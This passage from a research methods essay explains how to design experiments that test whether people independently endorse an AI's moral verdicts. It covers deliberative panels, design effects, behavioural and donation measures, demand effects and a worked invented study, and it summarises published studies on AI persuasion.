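Navajas and colleagues also had 98 people rate the cases twice, with a quiz about city populations in between. Combining these people into imaginary groups of three didn't reproduce several of the main findings, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain them. But the 98 people were undergraduates with an average age under 20, while about two-thirds of the Buenos Aires audience was 35 or older. Randomly assigning some of the audience to the quiz would have given a better control.

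Moderators can limit dominant speakers by giving everyone equal time. Keshmirian and Sofia Bonicalzi observe that equal time makes groups worse at perceptual tasks, in which some members are more accurate than others. In ethics, nobody agrees on how to identify the most competent member, so equal time seems a sensible default. With 50 groups, the effects of forceful speakers for and against the verdict should roughly cancel out, unless one side's supporters are generally more forceful. Recordings of speaking time would help show whether one side is more forceful.

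The organisers have influence too, because they choose the question, the facts and the experts. Having opponents write the briefing together reduces the risk of bias, but the opponents may all overlook the same consideration. Researchers can also commission a second briefing from a different team and give it to a random half of the groups. A difference between the two halves' final judgments would show how much the organisers' choices mattered. The AI's developer shouldn't choose either team, since it has an interest in the result.

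Random invitations don't prevent self-selection, because most people may decline. If the researchers ask the moral question before inviting anyone, they can check whether those who accept started with different opinions from those who decline. But even if 40% of each group endorsed the verdict at the start, people who enjoy discussion might still be more likely to accept and more open to changing their minds. The control group doesn't remove this problem, since its members accepted the invitation too. The panel's 55% therefore describes the kind of people who would accept, and may not hold for those who would decline.

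### Counting groups instead of people

Once panel members have talked to one another, their answers are no longer independent. One member's moving story about a broken promise may change the minds of 11 others, and counting them as 11 separate pieces of evidence would make the result look far too precise.

Let m be the number of people in each group, σ² the variance of one person's answer, and ρ the correlation between the final answers of two people in the same group. The variance of a group's average is

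(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent people it would be σ²/m. The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a hypothetical panel of 600 people deliberates in groups of 12 and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The panel therefore provides about as much information as 188 independent people (600 / 3.2 = 187.5).

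If the researchers treated the panel's 600 answers as independent, they would calculate a 95% margin of error of 4 points around its 55% endorsement and report that a majority endorses the AI's verdict. The correct margin is about 7 points, so endorsement in the population could be anywhere from 48% to 62%, and the researchers can't tell whether most people would accept the verdict. They can still say that deliberation increased endorsement, because the 13-point difference from the control group has a margin of about 8.

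Larger groups don't help much. With ρ = 0.2, a group of 12 counts as 3.75 independent people, and no group, however large, counts as more than five. Splitting the same 600 people into 100 groups of six lowers the design effect to 2 and raises the effective sample to 300, but each group then hears a narrower range of views. Bias in the briefing is also hard to detect unless it is large, because with 25 groups reading each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points.

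Researchers can estimate ρ from the final ballots. ρ should start near zero in randomly formed groups, so a later rise shows how much members have come to resemble one another.

The formula also treats the groups as independent. If all 50 hear the same experts, one brilliant speaker could sway the whole panel, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Running several smaller panels with different experts would expose that influence.

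### Keeping AI out of the room

Participants' private AI use does more damage on a panel than in an ordinary survey, because one person can pass an AI's argument on to everyone at the table. If 2% of participants ask a chatbot about the question, the chance that a group of 12 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹² = 0.22

So about 22% of the groups may hear what the AI thinks. At 5%, it would be 46%.

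During sessions, participants can hand in their phones and vote on paper. The organisers should also write summaries and translations without AI, and ask the experts to prepare their answers without it. Evenings are harder to control, because even participants who follow a rule against chatbots may see the AI-written answers that search engines often put above the results. Instead of searching, participants can use a printed library and leave factual questions with a researcher, who looks them up overnight and gives the answers to every group the next morning.

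Each morning, participants should also say in a confidential questionnaire whether they consulted an AI or heard from someone who had. Researchers should assure them that reporting either won't affect their payment. The main analysis should still include the people and groups who report exposure, because curious or undecided people may be the most likely to look something up. Researchers can report the number of affected groups and show how the result changes without them. Holding the panel in a single day would avoid the problem of evening exposure to AI, but it would leave people less time to think.

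These rules exclude AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants wrote down their opinions, the AI drafted statements that the whole group might support, and it revised them in response to participants' criticisms. This may be a good way to find common ground, but a panel that uses it isn't unaided, because the AI's drafting determines which concerns the group's statement emphasises and how they are worded. Researchers could measure the AI's effect by randomly assigning each group a human or AI mediator, then comparing members' private judgments.

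Replacing the participants with AI would be cheaper still, but so far it has worked badly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, the researchers created 498 AI agents from the survey records of real people. Among real panel members who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start and 59.2% after a three-day session. The agents' initial support ranged from 28.7% to 89.0%, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, most of the agents that chose a side favored halting construction for all six models.

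AI agents can also resemble human groups for different underlying reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six models became more willing to accept directly harming one person to benefit others when they discussed dilemmas in pairs or threes. Some human groups shift the same way because they become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models either gave less weight to moral norms or became more impartial between strangers and familiar people. A simulated panel that matched real people on one dilemma could therefore differ from them on another.

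## Measuring endorsement by behaviour and money

In most of these designs, people endorse a verdict by answering a survey question or marking a ballot. Their answers may have no consequences for them. A participant can say that promises should be kept without keeping their own, or say so because the researchers seem to want that answer. Answers to related questions also may not change together. For example, Teng and colleagues' chatbot shifted ratings of immorality but had inconsistent effects on ratings of deserved punishment.

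When expressing a view costs money, people have a reason to express it only if they mean it. For instance, researchers could turn the laptop dilemma into a real choice. Each participant agrees to sell a gift card to another participant for £2, then gets an offer of £3 from someone else. Keeping the promise now costs £1. Suppose 55% of the invented control group say that promises like this should be kept, but only 44% keep theirs.

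Some people who break the promise may never have meant what they said. Others may sincerely believe they should keep it but give in to the extra pound, which philosophers call weakness of will. The choice looks the same in both cases. Researchers can ask people afterwards whether they did wrong, but people can also answer that question insincerely. Some people who keep the promise will do so just to avoid an awkward message from the buyer, rather than on principle.

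### Five kinds of costly act

| Measure | What it can reveal | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Donation from a bonus | Whether people will give up money for a cause | Income, guilt, trust in the charity, wanting to look generous |
| Real purchase | Whether a verdict affects daily life | Price, taste, habit, friends |
| Binding vote | What people would impose on a group | Views about personal freedom, the small chance of deciding the result |
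| Effort | Whether people will give up time or comfort | Boredom, fitness, how busy they are |
| Willingness to pay to avoid an outcome | How strongly people object to it | Wealth, misunderstanding the procedure |

Donations are the easiest behavioural measure to arrange. In experiments by the marketing researcher Deborah Small and her co-authors, described by Knowledge at Wharton, people received five one-dollar bills, read a charity's letter and put as much of the money as they liked in an envelope. They gave anonymously, so they had less reason to donate just to look generous.

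A vote is binding if the researchers carry out the result. Rating how likely you are to vote for a policy, as Lyu and colleagues' participants did, commits you to nothing. But even a binding vote can cost each voter little in a large group. Suppose a group votes on whether to give everyone's £4 bonus to charity, and each of the other voters is equally likely to choose either side. In a group of 11, one person's vote decides the result about 25% of the time, so voting yes costs them £1 on average. In a group of 1,001, it decides the result about 2.5% of the time and costs 10p, so small groups give a better test. A vote against banning meat can also be misleading, since the voter may think that eating meat is wrong but that others should be free to do it.

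Effort is a suitable measure of endorsement for participants who have little money to give. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for a campaign group. Talking to a persuasive AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded.

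To measure willingness to pay, economists often use a random price. Suppose a participant has £5, and the researchers will buy a stranger a beef lunch unless the participant pays to replace it with a vegetarian one. She writes down the most she would pay, say £2, and a computer then draws a price between £0 and £5. If the price is £1.20, she pays £1.20 and the stranger gets the vegetarian lunch. If it is £3, she keeps her money and the stranger gets beef. Her best strategy is to write her true maximum, because if she writes more, she may have to pay more than the change is worth to her, and if she writes less, she may miss a price she would have paid. But £2 means less to a rich participant than to a poor one, so researchers can't use the amounts to compare participants' moral conviction directly.

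### Changing what students eat

Purchases can show whether a moral argument has any effect once people leave the study. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students in the meat group read a philosophy article, could watch an 11-minute video and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then examined anonymized purchases from the students' campus meal cards. According to Scientific American, the students didn't know their purchases were being examined.

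In the meat group, the share of meal-plan spending that went to meat fell from 52% to 45%. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a 2019 Daily Nous post on the preliminary results, reports no sign that students returned to old habits during the two months of data.

These purchases are much better evidence of serious endorsement than a questionnaire at the end of class, because students who don't know anyone is studying their lunches can't choose them to please the researchers. The charity group also helps rule out changes that affected everyone, such as a new menu. But the purchases don't show why the students changed. Some may have accepted the argument, while others may have found the video disgusting or started eating with a vegetarian they met in the discussion. Students who accepted the argument but couldn't give up burgers would look unpersuaded, and any meat bought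 off campus wouldn't appear in the data.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports a follow-up with 730 students. All of them read and discussed James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", and half also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Comparing the two halves shows the effect of adding the video but not the effect of the argument, because both halves had read it.

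These experiments also provide little evidence of what students would have concluded on their own, because the researchers chose an article on one side of the question and no group read a defence of eating meat.

### Arguments and photographs

*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a philosophical argument could persuade people to give to charity. The researchers used Peter Singer's argument that if we must save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even at some sacrifice to ourselves, we must also help children who are dying far away. They added an evolutionary explanation of why people care more about victims nearby, which is meant to weaken the idea that distance matters morally.

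The argument increased donations in their preregistered experiment. Its effectiveness did not differ significantly from that of an established emotional appeal, a picture of a single child in need, though this doesn't prove the two were equally effective. The comparison shows why donations are hard to interpret. A photograph gives no reason to think that distance is morally irrelevant, so someone who donates after seeing it hasn't necessarily accepted Singer's conclusion. The same could be true of some people who read the argument and mostly remembered the drowning child.

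Other rational appeals have had mixed success. In *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) call the evidence on whether such appeals influence moral behaviour inconclusive.

### When AI changes what people do

AI can influence the sacrifices people make as well as their opinions, so willingness to make a sacrifice for a moral view doesn't show that a person reached it independently.

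Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) used an early example of this design, a dice game, in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*. Two players each rolled a die in private and reported the result, according to VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds*. They earned money only if their reports matched, and higher numbers paid more. Nobody could tell whether a particular player had lied, but two honest players would match only one time in six, so frequent matches would show that some people were lying.

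Before reporting, participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, written by either a person or a language model. Some knew the source, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance of each. Dishonest advice made people more dishonest, but honest advice didn't make them more honest. This pattern was the same for AI and human advice, whether or not participants knew the source.

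Self-interest is the obvious explanation for why advice to lie changed people's behaviour and advice to be honest did not. Lying paid, so advice to lie gave people an excuse for something they were already tempted to do, though they may still have thought it was wrong. Researchers who tested only the honest advice would have concluded that advice had no influence on behaviour.

AI has since influenced charitable giving too. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters, also compared it with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

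In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, AI raised the average donation by 17.2p, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4p. In the revised version, the figures are 21.3p and 6.6p, a ratio of more than three. Both ratios are imprecise. In the first version, the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8p. The difference between AI and the canvassers was clearer, at 10.8p with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. The canvassers might have done better face to face.

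About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect on how much they donated. A real donation, like a survey answer, can therefore reflect a commitment that doesn't last.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI can also change behaviour without changing opinions much. They involved 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

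The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few versions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures increased mainly among those who already had. The AI probably prompted many signers to act on a view they already held. In a moral study, counting signatures alone would make this look like a change in endorsement.

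Behavioural measures therefore need the same arms as survey questions. In the gift-card example, the full invented results might be:

| | Say such promises should be kept | Keep their promise at a cost of £1 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55% | 44% |
| AI argues for keeping promises | 70% | 52% |
| AI argues against | 35% | 30% |

Here AI influence is 15 points on what people say and 8 points on what they do. The middle row, where most people would pay to act on the AI's verdict, can mislead on its own, because in the bottom row 70% break their promise after the AI tells them they may. Measured by behaviour, independent convergence is 44%.

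### Telling people what answer to expect

Researchers can test how much of their results a demand effect could explain, whether they measure words or behaviour. They deliberately hint at the answer they expect, vary the hint at random and measure how far people follow it.

A demand effect distorts the comparison between arms only when it differs between them. If everyone guesses that the researchers favour promise-keeping and adjusts their answer equally, the adjustment cancels out when the researchers subtract one arm's result from the other's. But people who have just read an AI's argument may guess that they are supposed to agree with it, while the control group has no argument to prompt that guess. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the AI's argument itself prompts the guess.

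de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. A weak hint told people that the researchers expected participants who saw those instructions to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. A strong hint said "You will do us a favor" if you do more, or less. The researchers tried these hints in 11 standard tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger.

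The two opposite weak hints produced answers that differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in many tasks the difference was not statistically significant. With strong hints, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations. Participants were therefore much more willing to please a researcher who asked outright than one who only stated an expectation.

To apply the method to the invented example, researchers would split both arms in two. They tell one half that they expect more agreement than usual and the other half that they expect less. Suppose the results are:

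| | Hint: more agreement | Hint: less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the verdict | 72% | 68% |
| No AI | 57% | 53% |

The hints move answers by 4 points in each arm. The smallest AI influence consistent with these results comes from assuming that demand had lowered the control group's answers and raised the AI arm's:

lower limit = 68 − 57 = 11 points

upper limit = 72 − 53 = 19 points

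So demand alone can't explain the 15-point effect. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the lower limit has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, which still leaves it well above zero.

This reasoning assumes that the hints are at least as strong as any cue in the rest of the study, and that people generally follow the hints instead of doing the opposite. The second assumption seems safe. When de Quidt and colleagues gave people strong hints between two rounds of the same task, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and only 5% moved the other way. The first assumption is a matter of judgment. For a yes-or-no question with answers near 55%, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations is about 6.5 points, which would put the lower limit for the AI's influence at 8.5 points. A difference of 0.6 is about 30 points, which would put the limit at −15. Researchers who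 think the AI's argument works like a direct request for a favour therefore can't rule out demand as an explanation. That seems an extreme view of an argument about keeping promises, but it would be reasonable if the AI had said "please agree with me".

For some effects, the range of estimates excludes zero even with the strong hints. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and some were paid for performance. The estimated increase in effort from payment was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations using the weak hints, and between 0.23 and 1.21 using the strong ones.

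But paying people doesn't remove demand effects. Among the tasks with real money, weak hints had some of their largest effects, 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, when participants decided how much to give someone else or how to respond to another player's offer or trust. Donating is a similar decision, so researchers who measure donations should test that measure with hints too.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the purpose or the expected result beforehand. In one, participants read a news story about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw a version that emphasised free speech. Revealing the researchers' expectations did not change the results on average, and even a cash reward for answering as expected changed them only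 occasionally.

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* may have found so little because many people who take online surveys don't read them carefully, an objection that the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes to Sood. If participants don't notice a hint, their answers can't be used to set a limit on demand effects. If only half the participants in the invented example noticed the hint, it moved those people by about 8 points, not 4. If everyone also noticed the cue in the AI's argument, the lower limit for AI influence would fall from 11 points to 7. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the end what result they think the study was meant to find, and check that the hints changed their guesses.

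De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from the evidence so far in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and good design is normally enough to deal with them. The meal-card experiment avoided the problem more completely because students didn't know anyone was tracking their purchases. Few moral verdicts leave such a convenient record, though, and researchers who observe people without telling them need a good justification and must strictly protect participants' privacy.

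## One study with all the parts, worked through

A control group, an opposite-verdict arm and a paid choice each rule out some explanations of agreement but not others. The study below combines them with most of the other designs to test a single verdict. The study and its results are invented for illustration.

The question is whether someone who has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 must still do so after getting a better offer online. When the offer was $300, participants in the real experiments by Landes and colleagues already leaned towards keeping the promise, so their agreement with an AI that said the same would reveal little about the AI's influence. The researchers in this example therefore try several offers in a pilot survey. Suppose that at $700, only 40% say the seller must keep the promise.

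For a study of convergence, it is better to choose a question that divides people than one on which AI has already proved persuasive. For their second experiment, Landes and colleagues chose dilemmas on which advice had clearly shifted answers in their first. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used 60 policy issues on which an earlier experiment had found relatively strong effects. Selecting questions this way makes sense for studying how persuasion works, but it would exaggerate how much AI usually influences people.

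### From sealed verdict to debriefing

Two months before the first survey, the researchers ask an AI the question in 50 new sessions. In 47, it answers that the seller must keep the promise, so they record that as its verdict. They then have it write a case for each side, with matching instructions and word limits. In a separate session, they ask it what share of people will endorse the verdict after reflecting without AI, and it forecasts 60%. The rival forecast is that the share will stay at 40%.

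The researchers seal the verdict and both forecasts, then preregister their analysis after testing it on simulated data. A trial run can catch mistakes like that of Lyu and colleagues, who reported that they had preregistered a multilevel analysis for data that turned out to have only one level.

In week 0, participants answer the laptop question among a dozen unrelated ones, which gives the baseline. Three weeks later, a computer randomly assigns everyone who returns to one of six arms. People who drop out before then can't make the arms unequal, because they were never assigned to one. Participants in every arm spend ten minutes on the dilemma and then say whether the seller must keep the promise.

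In week 9, participants answer the question again and make the gift-card choice, in which keeping a promise to another participant costs them £1. Half make the choice first, in case stating a view makes people act on it.

At the end, the researchers tell everyone who read a full AI argument that the AI wrote a case for each side and that a computer picked which one they saw. They also show them the opposing case. Revealing this earlier could change the results a lot. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. It moved people by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, by 13.1 with a label saying it was an AI, and by only 6.3 when the researchers also disclosed its instructions, which included hiding its aim to persuade.

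### The six arms and the panels

| Arm | What people read before answering |
|---|---|
| Unexposed reflection | A neutral summary of the dilemma |
| Verdict only | The AI's verdict, then the neutral summary |
| Reasons only | The AI's reasons for keeping the promise, with no recommendation |
| Both | The AI's verdict and reasons |
| Opposite verdict | The AI's verdict and reasons for taking the better offer |
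| Blinded pair | Unlabelled cases for and against keeping the promise, with half the arm reading each order |

People read fixed texts because an AI can be hard to hide in a live conversation. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked their participants whom they had talked to, 98% to 99% of each group said an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no label.

To check how easily readers can guess the verdict from the reasons-only text, the researchers ask a separate sample what they think the AI would recommend.

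Around week 3, another 600 people deliberate on unaided panels in 50 groups of 12, with 600 more as their control group.

### How many people it needs

In the invented example, the AI's reasons alone raise endorsement from 55% to 60%, and the researchers want to be able to detect an effect of that size. They aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't. The number of people they need in each arm is

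n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as decimals, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

Experiments on AI moral advice are usually much smaller. Landes and colleagues planned for 207 people per group in their third experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. When opinion is this evenly divided, five percentage points is about 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

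Making several comparisons also raises the study's risk of a false positive. If the researchers compare five arms with the unexposed one at the 5% level, and none of the texts has an effect, the probability of at least one false positive could be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Hackenburg and colleagues had to allow for this when they checked whether any individual human was more persuasive than AI. Three of their 318 estimates exceeded the AI's at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, so those three were no reason to think anyone was more persuasive.

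The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Testing each of the five at 1% replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.58 and raises the sample to about 2,277 people per arm. Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more real differences. The researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, and so on up to 0.05. They stop at the first p-value above its limit.

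Rauchfleisch and Jungherr applied Holm's correction within families of related hypotheses, while Hackenburg and colleagues treated each preregistered comparison as a separate question and made no correction. Correcting the five results together seems right here, because a researcher could use any one of them to claim that the AI changed people's moral views. The answers at week 9 and the paid choices form two further families. Correcting within each family still leaves up to a 14% chance of at least one false finding across the three families.

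The baseline reduces the number of people needed. If r is the correlation between first and final answers, adjusting for the first answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With r = 0.4, that is

2,277 × 0.84 ≈ 1,910

Dropout raises the required sample size again. In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, 34 of the 160 people (21%) did not complete all three waves. At that rate, the researchers need to start with about 2,430 people per arm, or 14,580 in total, for 11,460 to finish.

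The panels can't detect a 5-point difference. With a design effect of 3.2, they would need about 4,900 people to match 1,530 independent ones, so they can provide only a rough check on the unexposed arm.

### What to cut when money is short

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, a total of 50 minutes over the three sessions costs £10 a person, or roughly £115,000 for everyone who finishes. If travel, lost wages and a venue come to £400 for each panel member, the panels cost £240,000, so the researchers should cut them first. Without the panels, they won't know whether people who hear the facts and talk to opponents reach the same view as people who think alone.

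Before cutting an arm, the researchers can change the arms' sizes. All five comparisons use the unexposed arm, so the most efficient design makes that arm √5 (about 2.2) times as large as each of the others. This reduces the number of participants who must finish from 11,460 to about 10,000, but makes comparisons between the AI arms less precise.

The reasons-only arm is the next to cut. Without it, researchers can still compare the verdict alone with the full argument to see what the reasons add, but they can't tell whether the reasons would have persuaded people by themselves. If they then cut the verdict-only arm, they can no longer separate persuasion by reasons from deference. If they cut the blinded pair, they can't tell whether the AI's case withstands a good reply.

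The three remaining arms are the unexposed arm, the full argument and the opposite verdict. With only two comparisons to correct for, about 1,560 people per arm are enough, or 4,670 in total. Without the opposite-verdict arm, the researchers wouldn't know whether the AI could have led people to the opposite verdict just as easily. The unexposed arm should be the last one cut, because no combination of the others can replace its estimate of independent convergence.

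### How to read the results

| Pattern of results | Most likely reading | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| High endorsement in the unexposed arm and on the panels | Independent convergence | Whether people had already met the AI's view |
| High endorsement only when people see the verdict | Deference | Demand effects, and whether the verdict prompted people to think of their own reasons |
| Endorsement stays high against a strong counterargument, in both orders | The AI's case withstands that reply, but people still got the case from an AI | Whether equally skilled writers produced both sides |
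| The AI moves people equally far towards opposite verdicts | The AI is persuasive, and agreement with it is little evidence for either verdict | Whether both sides had the same room to move people |
| Only people who agreed at baseline agree at the end | The AI's verdict matches a view they already held, and its argument won over almost nobody else | Whether the unexposed arm shows the same pattern |

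More than one pattern can appear in the same study, as in these invented results. At baseline, 40% endorsed the verdict in every arm.

| Arm | Endorse the verdict at week 3 | Endorse it at week 9 | Keep a promise that costs £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed reflection | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 62% | 47% |
| Reasons only | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| Both | 70% | 66% | 50% |
| Opposite verdict | 35% | 45% | 37% |
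| Blinded pair | 58% | 58% | 46% |
| Unaided panels | 55% | Not asked | Not asked |

The 55% in the unexposed arm has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a small majority of people like these participants reach the AI's verdict without its help. The panels agree, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The AI's forecast of 60% was closer than the rival's 40%, though one good forecast is weak evidence of skill.

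At week 3, all five comparisons with the unexposed arm pass Holm's test. The largest p-value, 0.04, is for the blinded pair's 3-point lead. It passes because Holm's limit for the largest p-value is 0.05, but it would have failed Bonferroni's limit of 0.01.

Among people who rejected the verdict at baseline, 35% endorsed it after reflecting alone, compared with 55% after reading the AI's full argument. This 20-point difference is little evidence that the verdict is right, because the AI moved people at least as far in the opposite direction. Reading only the verdict also had about twice the effect of reading only the reasons, which suggests that deference played a large part.

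Most of the AI's influence disappeared when people read a reply. The blinded pair also had no AI label, but the missing label is unlikely to explain the 12-point drop from the full argument. In a preregistered equivalence test of their label, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The researchers should therefore report that 55% of people, not 70%, endorse the AI's verdict independently. They should add that only 45% of the unexposed arm kept a similar promise when doing so cost them £1.

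### Which parts published studies had

Several recent preregistered experiments include some of these parts:

| Experiment | Baseline | Arm without the AI's case | Opposite verdicts | Verdict tested without reasons | Source hidden | Delayed answer | Paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues, second experiment | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Landes and colleagues, third experiment | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
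| Lyu and colleagues, Study 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 weeks | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *DeliberationBench* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy experiments | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 5 to 10 months | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity experiment | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4.5 months | Yes |
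| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Yes | No | No | No | Unlabelled group only | No | No |

*DeliberationBench* also compared its results with earlier human panels. None of these experiments paired the AI's argument with a strong counterargument, so none combined unexposed controls, blinding, counterarguments and a delayed follow-up on a moral verdict.

The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to combining all four parts, but it lacked the counterargument and measured donations instead of moral judgments, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up. Among studies of moral judgment, the one by Teng and colleagues had a two-week follow-up and the one by Venerina and colleagues had a control group that worked alone, but neither tested the AI's case against a reply. These are only a few recent experiments, and a study that combined all four parts may exist.
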